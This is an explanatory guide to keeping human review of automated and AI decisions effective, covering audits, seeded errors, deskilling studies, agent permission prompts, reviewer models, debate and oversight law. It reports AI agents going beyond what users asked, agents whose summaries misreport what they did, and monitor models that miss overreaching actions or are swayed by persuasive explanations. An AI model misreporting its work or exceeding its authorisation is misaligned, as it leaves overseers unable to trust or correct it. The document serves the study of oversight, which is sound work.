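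Neither kind of chart can detect a rule that was wrong from the first day, such as Robodebt's averaging, which would have produced a steady line. Charts also become unreliable if the office treats its officials' decisions as the right answers, because the system appears correct when officials follow its mistakes. The specialists therefore shouldn't see the system's answer. Hospitals have a similar problem when a model's alerts influence the diagnoses that researchers later use to test it, and according to Wong and colleagues, the problem has no standard solution. A review of the medical literature, *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, calls for more guidance on how to monitor these systems in practice.

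### Measure what the reviewers catch

The office can test its reviewers with seeded errors, which are known errors placed among real files. Airports do the same with threat image projection, in which software inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener has a limited time to report the threat and then sees a message saying it was artificial. The airport learns how many of these images each screener catches, and screeners get practice and feedback on threats they would otherwise hardly ever see.

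The scores are hard to interpret because a screener may do badly when the software happens to show her difficult images. A knife seen edge-on in a crowded bag, for example, is much harder to spot than a pistol lying flat. In 2005 Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger, two psychologists in Zurich, concluded that an airport using the scores to judge individual screeners needs to pool a large amount of data and use a large, representative library of threats. It also has to allow for differences in difficulty between images.

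Projected images also test only one part of airport security. In 2015, according to results leaked to ABC News, undercover testers got mock weapons or explosives past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Some of those failures involved searches of people, which an image on an X-ray screen can't test.

The benefits office could add 20 seeded errors a month to its 1,000 irregular claims. It should copy real errors that specialists found in the audit, change the names and dates, and block the files so that no payment or letter can go out. If the official rejects 12 of the 20, her measured catch rate is 60%, but her true rate could be from 36% to 81%. After ten months at the same measured rate, the range narrows to about 53–67%. The office also needs to include some files that specialists have confirmed are right, to measure her false-rejection rate.

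The seeded errors may be easier to catch than the real ones, because the office can only copy errors that somebody has already found. Seeding also makes errors more common, which can make a reviewer more willing to object. Adding 20 errors to 1,000 irregular claims that already contain 155 will make little difference, but adding 20 to 1,000 straightforward refusals that contain five would raise the total to 25. Officials may also resent what looks like a trap. The office should tell them that it seeds errors, show them each one afterwards and avoid disciplining anyone over one month's score.

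Sharing the results can also make the work less tedious. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many checked every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred approaches such as using what they knew of the system's strengths and weaknesses to look for unjustly awarded points. The researchers didn't measure whether this caught more errors.

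#### Why an override rate says little

The software records override rates automatically, but a rate by itself doesn't show how many errors officials catch, and a change in it can be just as hard to interpret. Suppose officials override 135 of the 1,000 irregular claims one month, and 91 some months later:

| Situation | Errors by the system | Errors caught | Right decisions rejected | Overrides | Errors after review |
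|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 155 | 93 | 42 | 135 | 104 |
| Later, if the system has improved | 75 | 45 | 46 | 91 | 76 |
| Later, if the officials have become less attentive | 155 | 62 | 29 | 91 | 122 |

The override rate falls from 13.5% to 9.1% whether the system improves or the officials become less attentive, although the results get better in the first case and worse in the second. A sudden change in the rate is worth investigating, and so is an official whose rate is far from her colleagues'. Testing officials with seeded errors would show which change had happened, because they still catch 60% of errors if the system has improved but only 40% if they have become less attentive.

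#### Estimating the errors nobody found

Two reviewers can estimate how many errors they have both missed. Suppose they separately check the same files. One finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second reviewer therefore found half of the first reviewer's 60. If she found half of all the errors, there must be 100, because her 50 are half of the total. In general, the estimate is

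60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100.

Together they found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different errors, so about 20 of an estimated 100 remain. Biologists use the same method to count fish, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. With numbers this small, the total could be about 16 higher or lower, although it can't be less than the 80 errors already found.

The method assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every error is equally easy to find. Suppose the files also contain 40 errors caused by false wage reports, with no payslip to reveal them. Neither reviewer can find these, so the lists and the estimate stay the same. The office would believe that 20 errors remained when there were 60.

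The estimate is too low even if the hidden errors are hard, but not impossible, to find. Suppose there are 50 easy errors, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 50 hard ones, which each has a 20% chance of finding. Each reviewer will find about 55, and 42 or 43 will be on both lists. The estimate will be about 71 instead of 100, because the two lists overlap mainly on the easy errors. The estimate can also be too high if one reviewer concentrates on wages and the other on housing costs, because their lists will hardly overlap.

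### Keep the reviewers' skills

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge doubted that a person could usefully monitor a computer and explained why the person might get worse at the job. She pointed out that designers automate the parts of a task that are easy to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Operators then have to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the work is hardest, but they no longer get daily practice. They therefore need more training than before. Bainbridge added that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators intervene so rarely.

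She also saw that the problem could take years to appear. The first people to monitor an automated plant had usually run it by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. She suggested letting operators take manual control briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator, although a simulator cannot include unforeseen faults.

#### Colonoscopy with and without AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the most direct evidence on loss of skill in medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of doctors' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

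In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marked possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. From then on, the system was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the system's introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

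| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI system arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the system off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the system on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it still fell after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the system become less motivated and less focused when it is off. If so, earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison groups had been using it too.

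The study wasn't randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The patients may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The last row of the table is some evidence of this, since the detection rate was no higher with the AI system on than before the system arrived. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

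The doctors also had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. To rule out other trends, the researchers argue that such doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in three months. For the same reason, a lapse in attention is more plausible than a loss of ability.

In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) objected to treating the result as a reason to abandon AI. They argued that doctors who have a reliable aid may shift their attention to other parts of the examination, and that this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the aid is missing or wrong. In a reply published alongside the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

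#### Later studies

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI system. Among the experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% afterwards. Among the less experienced, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, which was not clearly different from the starting share after adjustment.

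The study found no loss of skill, but it can't rule one out. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, almost as large as the one in Poland. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using the system altogether, while the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI.

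A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, with more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies, also found no decline in doctors' performance when they worked without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study took place at a single centre and that some of its authors had helped to develop the system. Gains from three years of ordinary practice could also have hidden a small loss of skill.

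These studies don't establish that using AI makes experienced people lose their skills, and they provide little evidence about people who learn the job with AI from the start. Practice without the system takes little enough time to be a sensible precaution anyway. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling this practice and measuring performance with and without AI separately. If each of the benefits office's five officials decided 20 claims a month without the system's answer, each would spend ten hours a month on them, and together they would produce 600 answers every six months. If their accuracy then fell from 90% to 84%, the office could be fairly sure that the change wasn't due to chance.

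### Decide in advance when to stop

The tests protect claimants only if bad results have consequences. Robodebt continued for years after critics had identified the fault. An office should therefore decide what will make it suspend a system before it starts using it, and give the power to someone who has no target for the number of decisions. The benefits office could adopt these triggers:

| Trigger | What the office does |
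|---|---|
| The monthly audit finds 14 or more errors in 300 decisions | Holds all automatic refusals and audits another 300 decisions at once |
| The second audit also finds 14 or more | Suspends automatic decisions until it has found the cause |
| A test on copied files confirms a fault | Sends every claim that the fault could affect to an official |
| Earnings totals before and after processing don't match | Holds the affected decisions that day |
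| Officials catch 24 or fewer of 60 seeded errors over three months | Stops counting their review as a safeguard and adds a second reviewer |
| The supplier changes the model or the rules | Runs the new version silently on current claims before using it |

The figure of 24 comes from the same calculation as the control chart. Officials who catch 60% of errors would catch 36 of the 60 on average, and would rarely catch as few as 24 by chance.

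Suspending the system can also do harm. Officials working alone are wrong in 3% of claims, so giving them all the work would increase errors unless the system's error rate had risen above 3%. Fourteen errors in a sample of 300 is 4.7%, but the true rate could be as low as 2.6%, so the office should draw a second sample before it suspends the system entirely. That sample would take each of the five officials about 30 hours, or most of a working week.

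The office also needs enough people to do the work by hand. Deciding all 10,000 claims, with appeals, would take 34 officials. If officials took over only the 1,500 straightforward refusals and kept their other work, the office would need almost nine. It has five, so it would have to borrow staff or make people wait. Suspending the system only for claims that a known fault affects is much easier. Deciding the 60 claims with doubled wages by hand would take 30 hours a month.

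Before the office restarts the system, it should find the cause, correct it and rerun the affected months on copies of the files. It also has to reopen the decisions made in those months. If the error rate doubled and the control chart took three months to show it, the system would have made about 600 extra wrong decisions by then, and some of those claimants would still be without the benefit.

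## Review the work of language models and agents

A language model such as ChatGPT can return a ten-page report or a working program, while the benefits system returns a yes or a no. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as opening files, running commands or sending letters. An agent may take hundreds of steps to complete one request.

A model can take a minute to write a report that takes an hour to check, and its writing is just as fluent when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people took fluent writing, or the presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. When an agent works in steps, later steps also depend on earlier ones, so one mistake can spoil the result. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only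 about 67% of the time.

The reviewer may also have to rely on the system's own account of what it did. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of a summary that describes trial accounts as excluded, although the database query included them.

### An average that leaves people out

Suppose a manager at the benefits office gives a model a spreadsheet of the 1,000 claims with irregular earnings and asks for the claimants' average earnings last month. The earnings column has figures for 800 people, totalling £720,000. The other 200 cells are blank because those people earned nothing. The model writes a program that drops the blank rows, divides £720,000 by 800 and reports an average of £900. The correct average is £720. The program runs without a warning, and the model writes in its summary only that it "cleaned the data".

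| Check | What the manager compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether the figure looks reasonable | £900 with what claimants usually earn | Misses the error |
| Average the column again in the spreadsheet | £900 with £900 | Misses the error, because the spreadsheet's average function also skips blank cells |
| Count the rows | 800 rows used with 1,000 supplied | Exposes the error |
| Use a control total | £900 × 1,000 = £900,000 with the £720,000 that employers reported | Exposes the error |
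| Fill the blanks with zeros in a copy | £900 with a new answer of £720 | Exposes the error |

The row count is the easiest of these to check. The manager can ask for it with every analysis, along with a reason for any difference, and confirm the total in the original file.

None of the checks shows what a blank means, so somebody who knows how the office fills in its spreadsheets has to settle that. If the 200 employers had not reported yet, £720 would be unreliable too. Assuming that nobody earned more than £2,000, the true average could then be anywhere from £720 to £1,120.

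The mistake can also affect later work. If the manager asks for a forecast and the model deducts 63p of benefit for each pound earned, it will overestimate deductions by £113,400 a month. Someone who checks only the forecast could miss the mistake, because the multiplication is right.

### How often people find such errors

In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) counted silent errors by an existing data-analysis agent on 1,054 test tasks. It returned a normal-looking but wrong result in 405 of them, or 38%. In one example, an agent combined two tables and lost a year of data. Their own system, which records row counts and the share of blank cells and checks some proposed steps against the data, reduced the silent errors to 289. It helped much less when the agent had chosen the wrong data for the question, because a program can run correctly while answering the wrong question.

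The choice of model matters too. In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), the best of several models prepared survey data that gave exactly the right results in later analyses. The worst model mishandled missing values for income and sex. Its programs ran without warnings, and the researchers found the errors only by comparing the data cell by cell with a correct version.

Users seldom have a correct version to compare against. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to look for flaws in a model's analyses of sales data. The participants read plain-language descriptions that the researchers had corrected to match the code. They also saw repeated warnings that the AI made mistakes, and the best three performers earned a bonus. No flaw was found by all ten, and everyone missed some serious ones. They noticed explicit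 mistakes more often than omissions, which suggests that a manager may not notice 200 missing rows.

In one task, the model had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. In a second survey, eight of nine noticed when the description set out the steps separately, but four of nine did when it also listed alternatives to each step. These groups are too small to show that the layout caused the difference.

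Experts do better but still miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked a model's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. That gives a d′ of about 1.1, compared with the 1.90 assumed for the benefits official. The experts caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest.

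### Approving an agent's actions

An agent can do harm before anyone reads its report. Many agents therefore work in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and ask the user for permission before doing anything outside it.

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some of these requests contain only the question "Allow this action?", while others show a command, the exact changes to a file, or a plan for the whole task. Most products in use show a command on a single line, which even a programmer can find hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code that file contains.

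The request may also include a description written by the model. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends putting the software's warning first, because a dangerous command can come with a calm description. If an agent at the benefits office were about to send refusal letters, a useful request would warn that the letters can't be recalled once sent, and give the number of letters, the usual monthly number and a link to the list of recipients.

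#### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its programming agent accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. As with the Polish job centres, a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading the requests, because most commands are harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working, rather than growing trust.

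Anthropic also ran an experiment to better gauge how closely people read the requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

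Users learn from each harmless request that approving is safe, and reading carefully delays the work they are trying to finish. Dangerous commands are also rare, which makes them easier to miss. Some users stop looking altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

A separate model, which Anthropic sells as part of the same product, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). The testers refused only six that it allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result. The testers had no projects of their own to protect, and an engineer about to change her company's payment system would probably read more carefully. Even so, the testers' catch rate of 13.6% is so low that an office shouldn't count routine approvals as a strong safeguard without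 testing them.

### More code than reviewers can read

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a target of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer using AI. Output per developer had roughly doubled by April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

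The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers were not necessarily doing less. If the company went from 1,000 pull requests a month to 3,100, the number with a written comment from a person would have risen from 390 to 651, but the number that nobody reviewed would have risen from 110 to 992.

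The lack of review matters more because the typical pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61, and the additional pull requests included proportionally more new features and bug fixes. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence against unnoticed faults, especially since people were reading a smaller share of the changes. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and placed no limits on its use, so other companies may see smaller effects.

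Open-source projects show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review generally declined as evidence of AI-written code increased. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor submitted. Contributors who submit the most may get less review whether or not they use AI.

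Programmers disagree about what role people should have in code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes one company's instruction to its agents that people must not review code, while others insist that a person should remain accountable for every change.

### Fewer checkpoints, better chosen

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of agents makes people worse at overseeing them. The user has to supervise the agent while pursuing her own goal, and it produces more material than she can read. Frequent requests tire her, and because the agent does the work, she gets less practice at the skills she needs to judge it. If developers train the next version on her approvals, they may reward confident summaries that a tired person will accept.

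The evidence is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about attention, at least over a single session. The claim about lasting loss of skill rests largely on evidence from other kinds of work, and the results of the colonoscopy studies conflict. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential risk they have not measured. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen.

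The proposed remedies include showing all of an agent's changes together after it finishes a unit of work, requiring explicit approval before serious actions, planting known errors, and dropping productivity targets that discourage careful review. Another is to have software check whatever needs no human judgement, which leaves people more time for the rest.

Figures from OpenAI illustrate how much time this could free. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions by the company's programming agent, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user. A reviewing model approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases, and users had to decide the other three. At 15 seconds each, 720 requests would take users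 three hours, so they could spend an hour on each of the three decisions left to them in the same time.

This is a good exchange only if the right cases reach the user. In OpenAI's tests on artificial examples, the reviewing model let through 9.7% of actions that went dangerously beyond the user's request. An organisation should therefore also decide which actions need human approval based on their consequences, regardless of the model's output. The benefits office could let an agent read files and draft letters freely but require an official's approval before it sends a letter, makes a payment or deletes a record. OpenAI advises users who face too many routine reviews to adjust the sandbox first, so that common safe work doesn't need approval.

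Asking people to approve plans may work better than asking them to approve single commands. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections may reflect preferences rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. If a plan for the spreadsheet included "drop 200 rows with no earnings", the manager could object before the model calculated anything. She would still need the row count afterwards to confirm that the program followed the plan.

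### Critiques and debates

A model can also help a reviewer by criticising another model's work. The reviewer doesn't have to trust the critic if it points to something she can check. For example, she can confirm in a minute that a program drops 200 of the 1,000 rows, but a criticism like "the method may be biased" is too vague to check.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise code. The models caught more bugs than people paid to review it but reported more problems that did not exist. People working with a model, who contributed mainly by discarding its bad criticism, caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

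In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. This should help the judge if exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this method in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read and quote. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. For weaker models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

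These judges had a lot to gain because the quotations gave them facts they otherwise lacked. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate again helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. Judges did consistently better with debate than with a single adviser randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. An official who has read the whole file may therefore gain less from a debate than a manager who doesn't have time to read it.

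### A second model as the reviewer

When nobody has time to read a model's work, an organisation may let a second model accept or reject it. Unlike the short program that checks a mathematical proof, this reviewer can misjudge a step. The organisation therefore needs to measure, as it would for an official, how often the reviewer catches faulty work and how often it rejects sound work.

Anthropic tested its reviewing model on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The model missed 17% of them, although with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, doesn't authorise overwriting its history. Anthropic doesn't recommend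 the model as a replacement for careful human review of critical systems.

Anthropic shows this model the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive explanation can't influence it. Adding the explanations and the agent's tool results made it worse at recognising actions that went too far.

#### When a longer account causes more rejections

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a different problem with such explanations. In 19 tasks, five models checked an assistant's restaurant recommendations, each of which either met all of a user's requirements or broke one. The models also saw customer reviews, which always included the evidence of any error. For each recommendation, the researchers kept the evidence the same but varied the procedural trace (the assistant's account of the steps it had supposedly taken) and whether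 each customer review named the restaurant it described.

The models caught at least 99% of the errors on average, with or without a trace. But when the reviews did not name the restaurant, the models wrongly rejected 39% of the correct recommendations without a trace and 60% with a trace that described checking every requirement. Their sensitivity hardly changed, but they objected more readily, with their criterion moving from −0.94 to −1.59. One model's wrong rejections rose from 58% to 98% with the detailed trace, while two of the five models barely changed.

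Missing restaurant names partly explain the wrongful rejections. When the models rejected a recommendation, they often gave the reason that they could not tell which restaurant a review described. Naming the restaurant beside each review reduced wrongful rejections considerably, but in three of the models they still rose with the length of the trace. Three of the models were about 7 to 16 points less confident when they wrongly rejected a recommendation than when they rightly accepted one, so their confidence scores gave some warning. But the model that rejected the most correct work averaged 94.4% confidence in its wrongful rejections and 94.9% in its rightful acceptances.

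Half of the recommendations in the experiment were wrong. The same error rates would do far more harm in the benefits office, where the detailed trace would help the models catch about three more errors a month but make them reject about 2,060 more correct decisions. The experiment also can't show whether a trace makes a model miss an error that is hard to see, because the evidence was always on the screen.

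### Shared blind spots

A second model may make the same mistake as the first because both learned from similar material. If most of the programs in that material drop blank rows before averaging, the reviewing model may treat this as good practice. Chen and colleagues also cite research showing that models tend to rate their own outputs more highly because those outputs are familiar to them.

Language models tested in 2025 missed several kinds of errors in datasets and spreadsheets. *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) added 10 to every 2016 value in one column of a hotel-booking dataset, and none of the models it tested noticed. Each value looked ordinary by itself, and the models rarely compared one year with another. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) had 20 models look for 12 planted errors. The best found all 12, but many of the others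 missed the same kinds of error, including obviously odd numbers.

A model can also appear to have checked something when it hasn't. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) describes a test in which researchers swapped columns and rows in a table of data taken from published sources, putting wrong entries in 40 cells. The model accepted all 40 and cited page numbers as evidence. Newer models may well do better on these particular tests.

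Suppose models carry out 1,000 analyses for the benefits office and get 50 wrong. A reviewing model that catches 90% of errors would miss five. But if 20 of the 50 come from dropping blank rows, and the reviewing model doesn't treat that as an error, it will catch 27 of the other 30 and miss 23 in total. A third model that also accepts dropped rows would probably find most of the remaining three and none of the 20. An official could find all 20 by comparing the number of rows supplied with the number used, without knowing how any of the models worked.

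## Show that the oversight is real

A regulator or a court may ask the benefits office to prove that a person, and not only the software, decided a claim. How several laws apply now depends on whether a person did. These laws describe what a reviewer should be able to do, but they don't set a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an office can follow their wording closely and still correct few errors.

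### What the law asks of a reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR, which the CJEU applied to credit scores in *SCHUFA*, restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data-protection authorities' guidance on that word, which Green quotes, says a person's oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", so the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and has to consider all the relevant data. An official who signs 10,000 decisions at 58 seconds each may have the authority but can hardly consider all the relevant data in that time.

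Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

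A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose the software produces 100 false matches and each checker, working independently, rejects 60% of those she sees. Then 16 get past both. If the second checker knows the first approved a match, and therefore rejects only 20% of the remaining 40, 32 get past. But EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, border control, migration and asylum, the fields where authorities are most likely to use the technology.

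The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include decisions on public benefits, hiring and credit. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Software that only carries out rules written by people generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI, so Universal Credit's calculator and Robodebt's averaging would probably not be subject to these duties. The GDPR does not distinguish between such software and AI.

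#### Britain and Canada

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. The new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, and Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they are not retroactive. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it tells the people affected about the decision, lets them make representations, provides human intervention on request and lets them contest the result. Tighter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, describes the change as one from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

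The safeguards apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in a decision. The same phrase appears in the rules for law enforcement, *Automated processing and significant decisions* (2018), as amended, although those rules cover only adverse decisions. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), published as a draft on 31 March, says the reviewer should have discretion to alter the outcome, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take account of the data behind the decision. She has to review every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because they miss some people's decisions, and designing the system or typing in its data doesn't count either. The organisation should also keep a record of how the reviewer took part. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling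 guidance*, and the ICO's older guidance stands until the new version is final.

If the benefits office were British, the arrangement described earlier would include both solely automated decisions and decisions with meaningful human involvement. The system grants about 7,500 straightforward claims a month by itself, and those decisions are solely automated despite the random audit. The office also holds 1,500 refusals a month for five days so that an official can stop them. These have meaningful human involvement only if she reviews each one. If she is ill for a week and about 375 refusals go out unread, those are solely automated too, and the office owes those claimants the safeguards. It would be simpler to give the safeguards to every claimant.

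Many organisations seem to fall short of this standard. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools without effective oversight.

Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, federal agencies rate each system's impact on a four-level scale, based on the harm its decisions could do. In the 2021 wording that Green quotes, a person must intervene at specific points in decisions at the upper two levels, and "the final decision must be made by a human". This avoids much of the argument over whether a decision is solely automated, but a hurried official can still satisfy the wording by clicking "approve".

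### The right to an explanation

A person who wants to challenge an automated decision first needs to know what it was based on. The CJEU ruled on this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found her creditworthiness insufficient. She asked the credit agency for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires.

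The CJEU held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. The benefits office could meet that standard by telling a claimant the smallest change that would have altered its decision.

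After *Dun & Bradstreet*, a company that claims trade secrecy, as SCHUFA did, must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law cannot automatically deny access because a trade secret is at stake.

The GDPR guarantees this information "at least" for decisions covered by Article 22. An organisation that persuades a court that a person made the decision may therefore owe the claimant less of an explanation. That gives it a reason to add a reviewer whether or not she catches anything. (The judgment doesn't bind British courts, though they may take it into account.)

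### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by what they ask for:

| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | The GDPR | An agency can escape the restriction by adding a nominal reviewer |
| Stress the reviewer's discretion | 14 | Canada's directive | People often override good advice and follow bad advice |
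| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines it precisely, and its usual ingredients do little to improve decisions |

The numbers are a rough guide, because Green found the documents by searching, and ten of them concern American risk scores for criminal justice and child welfare. The survey also predates the final AI Act and Britain's new law.

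His first objection is that people cannot do the job. Much of his evidence resembles the experiments and court studies already described. He adds that police officers in London, checking matches from live facial recognition, judged three times as many correct as actually were. He acknowledges the Allegheny study as an exception. The evidence counts against the assumption that a reviewer will catch most errors, but it doesn't show that reviewers are useless when they have good information of their own.

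Green also argues that requiring a reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the COMPAS risk score at sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required a written warning about the score's problems and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use one that isn't allowed to change any.

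The same reasoning applies to overrides. If an agency distrusts a system so much that it expects staff to correct it regularly, Green thinks it should improve the system or stop using it. Even a perfect reviewer would not justify an unjust purpose. If a city shouldn't be tracking people's faces, checking each match carefully only makes the tracking easier to defend.

#### Evidence before use

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify both the system and its oversight before using either. The agency would first show that the task suits an algorithm and that the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection. It would then test whether people can oversee the algorithm, first with volunteers in a laboratory and then with the staff who will do the work. The public or an elected body would review the agency's report and could refuse approval. Under a similar rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts,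 city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

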